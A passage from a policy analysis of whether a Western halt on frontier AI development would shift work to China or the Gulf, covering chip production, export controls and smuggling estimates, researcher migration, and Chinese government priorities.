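| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Huawei leads; Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also design chips |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Probably no advanced machine of its own until after 2030 |
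| Making the processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC packs in about half as many transistors per square millimetre |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT and XMC are only starting volume production |
| Electricity for data centres | Many | A large Chinese advantage |

The United States does few of the steps in chip manufacturing. Its control depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, so even if it imposed a restriction alone, it would need allies' help to keep chips scarce elsewhere. A war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply for everyone, but China is about 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. In China, $15.20 of every $1,000 of final spending goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

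Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but each is much weaker, so together they will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

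Huawei's main constraint at the moment is memory. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the best AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. Chinese factories can supply enough of this memory for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining half a million or so depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory after that, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of what Nvidia makes.

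Chinese memory production is growing fast, so the memory shortage should ease. Processors then become the bigger problem. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China can't buy them. SMIC therefore has to build up fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slow and expensive. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from about threefold to ninefold.

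Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes an eighteenfold increase in Chinese memory production. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2028. That would compare poorly if American frontier development continued. During a long halt, it would matter more that a single year's production was six to nine times all the compute China had at the end of 2025. A halt could therefore rely on the weakness of Chinese manufacturing for two years, but probably not for ten.

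These comparisons use the chips' rated performance, and real performance depends on software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese laboratories use it and report its faults. Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of the chip. Per dollar, Huawei's newest chip may roughly match Nvidia's on this measure, which makes it more useful for running an existing model than for training a new one.

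Forecasters disagree about how long the manufacturing gap will last. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and hoped for volume production by 2027, while Epoch AI doubts that a Chinese machine will arrive before 2030. The AI Futures Project expected significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls as badly as in 2025, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and extended them to equipment and components.

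### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has changed the strictness of its export controls several times since imposing them in October 2022. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it relented. China then restricted H20 imports, evidently because it preferred that its companies buy Chinese chips.

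In 2026 the rules first loosened and then tightened:

- In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China. It now judges each application. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States.
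- In May, the bureau confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters or Chinese parents need a licence wherever they take delivery. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned exporters that an address in Singapore or Malaysia made no difference.
- In July, the bureau gave the United Arab Emirates much easier access.
- In November, it restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries.

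Many chips still reach China through smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled in. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The total estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI's median guess is 25%. Two alleged schemes make up almost 90% of the publicly reported total, and courts had not ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI compiled them.

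An analyst at ChinaTalk similarly estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, well inside Epoch AI's range. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. Stewart also reports an odd gap in trade statistics, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025 but Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

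Smuggling has therefore raised China's compute by about half. That is a serious failure of enforcement, but without smuggling the national ratio would only have been about 13 to one instead of nine to one.

### Data centres in the Gulf and South-East Asia

Chips have also gone to places other than China. The United Arab Emirates has money and a May 2025 agreement with Washington to cooperate on AI. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the terms now in force and sorts buyers into several groups.

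Emirati government agencies may receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries may too: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, have the same right, but it expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep it, they must become American companies by that date or apply again. Everyone else, including state-owned corporations, needs a licence, although the bureau intends to look favourably on chips for MGX, another Emirati company.

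The US government could cut off some of these buyers more completely than others. It can order American companies to stop training frontier models anywhere, including in their data centres in Abu Dhabi. If a restriction applied only on American soil, those companies would have a reason to train in Abu Dhabi instead. G42 and Core42 would lose their easy access if the bureau let the date pass. The Emirati government is harder to control, because the chips it already owns would keep working after shipments stopped.

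Even so, a fleet that receives no new chips soon loses importance. If the world's stock keeps tripling every year, the fleet's share falls to a third of its starting level after one year and a ninth after two. The greater obstacle to a cut-off is probably political. In its own document, the bureau values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion and praises the Emirates' help in a recent military operation.

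In South-East Asia the worry is that Chinese companies will rent restricted chips instead of buying them. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy such chips in Malaysia, but it could usually rent time on chips that somebody else owned there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to stop this. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply data centres abroad that rent significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies headquartered in America. The bureau exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. It also threatens trade penalties against countries that tolerate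 evasion.

The renting rule should also apply in the Gulf, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as an end-use control, and the Emirati approvals don't override such controls. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licences. It is too early to say how well the rule works, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, about a quarter of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Renting abroad was evidently a substantial source of compute for Chinese companies, and one the US government can control, unlike smuggled chips.

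The administration seems to take remote access seriously. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury under Bessent and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### Is one well-supplied project enough?

CSIS argues that "national compute totals are not what matter", because a country needs only enough chips in one place to train one frontier model. It compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a smaller arsenal can be enough. In a paper written before the end of 2025, it judged that China could already match the largest American cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

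There is good evidence for this critical-mass argument. If one laboratory had all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, it would have slightly more computing power than SpaceXAI, which trains frontier models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* investigates whether that is plausible. Final training runs also use only a small share of research compute. If that share was the same at OpenAI in 2025 as in 2024, and about half of OpenAI's compute went to research, its final runs used the equivalent of about 84,000 H100s for the year. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has almost as many on paper, about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

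But a laboratory with only those 81,000 would need to know in advance what to train. Under a Western halt, it would have no new American model to copy, so it would also need computing power to find out what to train. The relevant amount is then all of OpenAI's research compute, about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had that much, but it would have had to put about 44% of its AI chips into one project.

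The requirement is also rising quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025. If its research compute also triples, it will reach 2.6 million H100-equivalents. China's stock at the end of 2025 plus everything Huawei makes in 2026 comes to 2.9 million, so a Chinese project would need about 90% of that total to keep pace with one American company. New imports and smuggling would lower that percentage somewhat. CSIS expects the approach to "hit a wall" once a single training run takes millions of chips, which it thought might happen by 2030.

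Pooling China's chips would also be awkward in practice, because they belong to competing companies, sit in many places and include several generations from Nvidia and Huawei that don't work well together. China has had a plan for a national computing network since 2022, but its target of 300 exaflops by 2025 was about a thirtieth of what the major American laboratories had at the end of 2024. CSIS suspects that the target may be deliberately modest, to avoid alarming Washington. The AI Futures Project's scenario generously assumes that China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project by 2027 while American compute stays scattered, and the leading American company still has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

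Deployment also needs chips, which matters more for transformative AI than for most milestones because transformative AI, by definition, has to change the economy. Jason Li of Epoch AI, whose work Stewart summarises, estimates that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million agents on frontier models at once, working as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. A country with a tenth of the chips would get the equivalent of 14 to 72 million extra workers. That would be very valuable to China, but it would fall short of an industrial revolution because the country already has more than 700 million people in work.

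This limit may not last. The same chips could run almost two billion agents on a cheap Chinese model, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. A project that trained a very capable model could also use that model to find cheaper ways to run it. And for people who fear a takeover by a single AI system, or its use as a weapon, the danger could come before AI changes the whole economy.

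The critical-mass argument is right that China has enough chips for a serious attempt at today's frontier, if the government is willing to divert them from other uses. The argument is much less convincing if frontier compute keeps tripling every year. A halt would change this, because Western laboratories' compute needs would stop growing while Chinese factories kept producing chips. China would still need enough compute to build transformative AI, and nobody knows how much that is.

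### If chips went unsold or the controls lapsed

Pacing would leave few chips unsold, because companies could use them to serve customers. A halt might leave more. If the other four American developers divide their compute as OpenAI does, the five together were using about three million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, roughly 14% of the world's stock. The owners would probably switch most of these chips to serving paying customers, and the chips would remain under American control either way.

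New chips are the greater danger. If a halt cut demand enough for Nvidia to redirect a tenth of its 2026 output to China, China would receive 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than its entire stock at the end of 2025 and 2.6 times what Huawei will make this year. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year and concluded that China couldn't make that much compute by itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those exports would raise China's stock from two million H100-equivalents to five million. Allowing such exports would defeat much of the purpose of a halt.

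The January rule offers some protection because it caps sales to China at half of American sales of the same product, so a fall in American demand would lower the cap. But a chipmaker that had just lost some of its best customers would have a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap.

Memory deserves as much attention as finished chips. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could provide, its output would rise from just under one million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Purchases on this scale would be less implausible if South Korean manufacturers were short of orders and free to sell, so a halt would need South Korea's cooperation even if no South Korean laboratory were near the frontier.

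Even if export controls lapsed, American companies might still buy far more compute than Chinese ones, at least at first. The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together, these estimates imply that American companies bought 6.4 times as much new compute. With the same budgets but no controls, they would have bought four times as much. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not easily pay to close the remaining gap themselves. The Chinese government could, but its treatment of the H20 suggests that it might rather protect Huawei.

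Letting ASML sell EUV machines to China would take longer to have an effect, because chip factories take years to build. But China could then make competitive processors itself, even if the controls on finished chips later came back.

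## Where the researchers are and whether they or their companies would move

Premise 3 is that an unrestricted country has the researchers it needs for frontier development or can get them. China largely has them already. Its laboratories could continue without Western recruits, so the main question for China is how much extra help they might gain from a restriction. The premise is harder to satisfy for a country like the United Arab Emirates, which would have to rely mostly on people and companies leaving the West to build a frontier laboratory.

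### Many researchers, few with frontier experience

The number of AI researchers depends on who counts as one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* identifies 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, based on their papers, datasets and models. Very few of them have worked on a frontier training run. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 265 authors on the safety report for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In an analysis of AI talent published in March 2026, The Economist found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including people in marketing, design and leadership.

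If each of the five big American developers had a team as large as GPT-5's, they would have about 2,400 such people between them, or 1% of the American total. This estimate is crude because it includes marketing staff and leaves out former employees and everyone hired since, but the group is probably in the low thousands.

Researchers who have trained frontier models are hard to replace because much of what they know isn't written down. A frontier run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and some of them fail. Sometimes the model's error rate suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The team then has to decide whether to wait, change the settings or go back to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. DeepSeek reported that it had no irrecoverable loss spikes while training V3, the model on which it built R1, and never had to go back to a saved copy.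 Readers can learn from this that a smooth run is possible, but not which of many small choices made it smooth or what went wrong in earlier attempts. Someone who worked on the run can tell a new team what to avoid.

Companies are also publishing less about how they train their models, so a rival gains more by hiring their staff. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset size or training time for several of their largest models.

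People gain this experience only on large training runs, which need a lot of chips, so a country short of compute also produces fewer experts. During a Western halt, Chinese teams would keep gaining experience from new runs while Western researchers would not. Someone who left California in the fifth year of a halt would know how people had trained models five years earlier. The loss of know-how to China would therefore do most harm early on, when the researchers' knowledge was still current.

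### Where top researchers train and work

Most studies of AI talent sample researchers who publish at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. The Paulson Institute, a think tank focused on US–China relations, traced the careers of 675 authors from 2019 and did the same for 2022. The Economist applied this method to almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025.

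| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | no figure | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The 2019 and 2022 figures for where people work come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

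The table probably overstates China's strength. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best Americans work at secretive companies that publish little, as The Economist concedes. The counting method also affects the results. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a viral chart of Chinese dominance at another conference. The chart gave each institution full credit for every paper it appeared on, however many partners it had. The table's figures therefore describe the large pool of trained researchers and are weak evidence about the few thousand with frontier experience. But 37% of NeurIPS authors work in China, so it has many people who could gain that experience.

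American research also relies heavily on people from China. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, the share with a first degree from China was 27% in 2019 and about 35% in 2025, when it roughly equaled the share with an American one. Between those years it was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If a restriction sent researchers abroad, this group would be the most likely to strengthen China.

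### DeepSeek's workforce

DeepSeek is the best-studied case of what Chinese universities can produce. Zegart and Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution and Stanford, took the 223 authors of the five papers it released between January 2024 and February 2025 and looked them up in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They found profiles for 211 people and a record of institutions for 201:

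- 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions.
- 197 (98%) had belonged to at least one Chinese institution.
- 49 (24%) had belonged to an American one, 31 of them for a single year.

Some of the American records look wrong. The institutions listed include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Fifteen of the authors were apparently still at American institutions in 2025, which would be odd for DeepSeek employees. The most likely explanation is that the catalogue mixed up people with the same name, which happens easily when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Such mistakes give people foreign careers they never had, so the home-grown share is probably higher than 55%.

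The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree, and Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes a team "entirely educated in China". These claims are too strong if even a few of the American records are right, though some of those records may reflect visits or jobs rather than degrees.

Name mix-ups would also inflate the citation counts that Zegart and Johnston use to dispute the claim that DeepSeek's staff were beginners. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 report. The two teams don't look very different on this measure, but it isn't reliable.

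In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update for the Hoover Institution, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which adds the papers on V3.2 and V4. The number of authors had grown to 356. Of the 271 with a known history, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been at an American one. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers.

For premise 3, the size of the team matters as much as its origins. DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on V3 and listed 18 as core contributors to R1. China can certainly find several times that many people. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese laboratories are held back by limited access to compute, which he attributed to export controls and limited capital. He did not say the same of their researchers, whom he credited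 with genuine innovations.

### Would Chinese researchers in America go home?

Zegart and Johnston's data can't support their conclusion from DeepSeek that the United States trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. They sampled people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so naturally most of those who had once been in America were back in China. Researchers who stayed in California to work for Google could not be in the sample. The update's finding that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China has the same flaw.

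Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who were then working in the United States and looked for them again six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Most stayed despite the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of Chinese university researchers in America said they felt racially profiled by the government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found similar retention among earlier graduates, with nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in America through 2018 staying for at least five years.

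Younger researchers are behaving differently. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist, and more researchers now never leave. Stanford HAI, whose data exclude researchers in China, reports that America's net gain of AI talent fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, though Fortune (2026) notes that more still enter than leave. So the United States is keeping the researchers it has but attracting fewer new ones. The effect of a halt of a year or two would depend mainly on the researchers already there, but over ten years it would also depend on how many new ones arrive.

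All of this evidence comes from a period when frontier work in America was continuing. The chance to do that work is a large part of why people stay, and they would lose it during a halt. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese laboratories can now offer that chance too. But 40 of the 87 who stayed are professors, whose jobs would hardly change under a ban on training the largest models. Another 41 work for companies, where many could move to products, customer service systems or safety research.

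Ten departures to China out of 100 in six years is about 1.7% a year. If a halt made the rate five times as high, about 17% would leave within two years. Roughly 2,400 Americans and foreigners in the United States have frontier experience. The share from China might be anywhere between 15%, the proportion of GPT-5's contributors with a Chinese degree, and the 35% found among NeurIPS authors. On these rough figures, between 60 and 140 experienced people would move to China. The upper figure is about the size of DeepSeek's research and engineering team on V3.

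The fivefold increase is a guess. Even 140 excellent researchers would add less than one might fear, because they would have to share the chips Chinese laboratories already have.

Averages can mislead here, though, because a few people matter far more than the rest. One of the ten who returned, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Another also founded a company, two took leading roles at big technology companies and five became professors at top universities. If a halt sent home only three people but one of them went on to found a company like Moonshot, the arithmetic above would leave out most of the effect.

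### Visas, pay and families

China is the easiest destination for the researchers it would most like to recruit, because Chinese citizens need no visa to go home. American immigration rules could also push them out. A foreigner on an H-1B, the usual work visa for specialists, generally has 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. If a halt led to lay-offs, enforcing this rule could send experienced researchers to China. The American government could easily prevent this by letting them stay.

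Other government policies are already making America less attractive. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links with China. Chinese-born researchers who had recently returned to China told the newspaper that good jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours and fierce competition.

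AI researchers still earn more in America. China's Qiming Plan offers researchers recruited from abroad salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. Even junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about three and a half times that. A halt might lower American salaries by reducing competition for staff, but companies would still have large revenues to spend on keeping people they expected to need later. A researcher who thought the halt would last six months would be unlikely to move their family to China.

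Researchers from other countries have less reason to choose China. Most would have to learn the language, and many object politically to working there. Under a purely American restriction, they could go to allied countries instead. The Economist counts 244 lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 in South Korea, 230 in Britain, 210 in Germany and 140 in Canada, compared with 1,810 in the United States and 2,152 in China. American companies already have research offices in several of these countries. Frontier work would therefore probably move first to London or Toronto, and extending the restriction to allied countries would prevent that.

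Some frontier researchers wouldn't want to continue their work abroad. For example, the laboratory employees who signed the July appeal for pacing are unlikely to emigrate to speed the work up.

### China's travel limits

China is making it harder for its own AI researchers to leave. Since early 2026, it has required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before travelling abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the policy to fears that Western companies would poach these staff. In September, the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The requirement isn't a blanket ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know exactly whom it covers.

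A broader regulation took effect on 15 September. It lets China's authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). People who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

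These limits help China keep the researchers it has, which supports premise 3. They also make moving back to China a much bigger decision, because somebody who leaves OpenAI for Beijing today may not be free to visit friends in California next year, or to return to the US if the American halt ends. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious people may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Those who leave early may then be reluctant to come back. Most of the migration data end in 2025, which is too early to show any of these effects.

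### Why companies would find it harder than people

Researchers can emigrate more easily than frontier companies can relocate, because a company also needs money, customers and chips, and most of these are American or under American control.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford figures reported by Fortune. The Chinese figure leaves out a good deal of state money, but the gap is still very large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. A company that left America to escape a restriction would need to replace most of its investors or persuade them to help it evade American law by funding it. The American government already limits American investment in some Chinese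 AI companies, and it could extend those limits to a company that moved to Dubai.

A company that moved could also lose customers. Chan notes that American AI companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do, and a good part of this comes from American businesses. If a restriction also banned American sales of models trained in breach of it, the company would lose the market that pays for its research. It would also have trouble getting chips.

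The law can also apply to a company's operations abroad. An American company's foreign branches are part of the company, and a court can fine the parent of a foreign subsidiary. Trained models are files that somebody could copy to another country in a day, but export-control law can cover them, as it did when the White House banned two of Anthropic's models in June.

American law can also restrict citizens who move abroad. Since October 2022, American export rules have required citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Congress could write a similar rule for frontier training. It would do little to restrict a French or Indian researcher who gave up American residence and left, though trade secret laws would still apply.

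Moving to Singapore did not put Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, out of Beijing's reach. Manus had become a Singapore company before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026, and InternetUA reports that it made Meta undo the purchase. This is a single case, and Beijing can press people in ways that American courts would not allow. But the United States can bargain with its chips, investors and customers, and China did not have that leverage over Meta.

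More plausibly, researchers would resign and found a new company abroad with foreign money. Such a company would have no American shareholders or parent, and if its founders weren't American, American law would have little power over them. They would still have to get chips and rebuild everything their old employer owned, from training data to the software that runs the clusters. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, took until early 2025 to release a model close to the frontier, even though it could hire freely in California and buy as many chips as it could pay for. A rival founded abroad in the first week of a halt would probably need at least as long.

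### The Emirates as a host

The United Arab Emirates is the obvious place for such a company. Its government is rich, wants the country to be an AI power, and does not tax salaries. It is also used to bringing in skilled people from abroad, since most of the country's residents are foreigners. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published its own language models, the Falcon series, since 2023.

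| What a frontier laboratory needs | What the Emirates have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Money | State funds that invest on the scale of the largest technology companies | Very little |
| Electricity | Oil, gas, nuclear and solar power | Cool weather, which makes data centres cheaper to run |
| Chips | Large deliveries under American licences | A supplier outside American control |
| Researchers | About 3,090 AI authors and inventors | A team with experience at the frontier |
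| Customers | A rich home market | Size, with only about 11 million people |
| Safety | Close military ties with Washington | Distance from the region's wars |

The Emirates has very few AI researchers. Stanford HAI counts 3,090 AI authors and inventors there, 1.4% of the American figure, and The Economist found only 28 lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 working in the country, compared with 157 in Singapore. Per head, it has slightly more AI authors and inventors than France but fewer than half as many as the United States. It is also gaining researchers. Its net inflow in 2025 was about a tenth of America's, which is large for a country with a seventieth as many researchers.

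Money could solve much of this for a state that can afford a frontier project. If 150 experienced people are enough for a serious attempt, as DeepSeek's example suggests, the Emirates would need to hire about 6% of the 2,400 such people in the United States. At $2 million each, they would cost $300 million a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

War may deter researchers from moving more than pay does. BCG (2026), a consultancy that tracks where skilled people move, found in June that international moves by researchers had fallen by 19% in a year, the steepest drop for any group. It thought it was too early to tell how conflict in the Middle East would affect the numbers. A researcher with children and several job offers might well choose Singapore or Zurich because they are further from the conflict, even though chips would be no easier to get there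 if Washington objected.

The Emirates would be a poor refuge from a restriction that Washington enforced abroad, because they need American permission to get chips. The government could still put chips it already owns into one project and staff it with researchers who had left California, which could reasonably keep the work going for a year or so. Without new deliveries, though, the project would soon fall behind, and the Emirates would have sacrificed a valuable alliance for it. If Washington ordered the halt but did not enforce it abroad, Abu Dhabi could become a serious contender within a few years.

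### Scattered teams

The objection about China usually assumes that work halted in one country will resume in another. Displacement is the share of halted work that does resume elsewhere. Researchers who move don't necessarily stay as productive, because part of their productivity came from the colleagues they left behind.

AI research is unusually concentrated. AI World analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that the three main hubs were Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. Companies in San Francisco constantly poach each other's staff, which spreads know-how among them. Within a laboratory, specialists in data, chip clusters, reinforcement learning, evaluation and other areas each hold part of the knowledge needed for a training run, and few people understand all of it. DeepSeek seems to have benefited from keeping its staff, since 31 people worked on all of its main papers.

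Suppose a halt broke up a team of 400. Half left AI research or took ordinary software jobs, and the other 200 went in equal numbers to Abu Dhabi, London, Singapore, Toronto and Beijing. Each city would get 40 people, probably with three experts in one subject and none in another. Although half of the researchers would have moved, they could do much less than half of the team's research, at least until the new groups filled their gaps. A host could avoid this by hiring a whole team at once, as Microsoft offered to do in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman there after the board dismissed him. So a team can stay together if it has a leader whom people want to follow and a host with money and chips ready. Microsoft had both, but no unrestricted country outside China could now promise the chips without American consent.

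Breaking up the world's most productive teams would delay transformative AI everywhere, but it could still improve China's chances of being first, because Chinese teams would stay intact and might gain some of the people who left. During a halt of a few months, American companies would probably keep their teams on the payroll and restart with most of them. After several years, the teams would have dispersed, many of their skills would be out of date, and the West would need time to rebuild before it regained its old speed. The time the West lost, h in the formula for the date of arrival, would therefore be longer than the halt itself.

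## Which governments and companies want to build transformative AI

A country could have enough researchers and chips to build transformative AI and still choose not to. Premise 2 is that a government, company or investor outside the West will want to continue frontier development after Western laboratories have stopped. Announcements are weak evidence of this, because anyone can claim to be building AGI. Spending heavily on frontier development or accepting serious risks for it is stronger evidence.

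The Chinese government and Chinese laboratories want somewhat different things, and people who argue about whether "China" is racing often have only one of them in mind.

### What Beijing wants

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, but want to use AI to improve factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. He says their main programme for this is "AI Plus", which applies AI to manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. In his account, China is instead competing in efficient models, adoption and robotics. He compares China's chipmaking programme to the Manhattan Project.

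In March 2026 China's government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. AGI gets one cautious line, which encourages researchers to explore ways towards it, and the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, notes that the Chinese term literally means "general-purpose AI", so officials may have in mind a versatile tool rather than a machine with human-like intelligence. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks they now mean AGI, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately, though she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Her argument about the wording is good, but encouraging researchers to explore AGI over five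 years is still a small commitment.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists how China views the technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they value it for what it does for other industries. Unlike Americans, Chinese leaders mostly don't ask whether each new result means AGI is close. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

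Beijing has also made sacrifices for these priorities. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips when Chinese laboratories were short of compute. According to Charles Sun of Yale in DigiChina's collection, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay half the normal price for power. These policies push companies to use weaker chips now in return for independence later. Beijing would be unlikely to adopt them if it believed that the first country to reach AGI would win everything and that AGI would arrive within two or three years.

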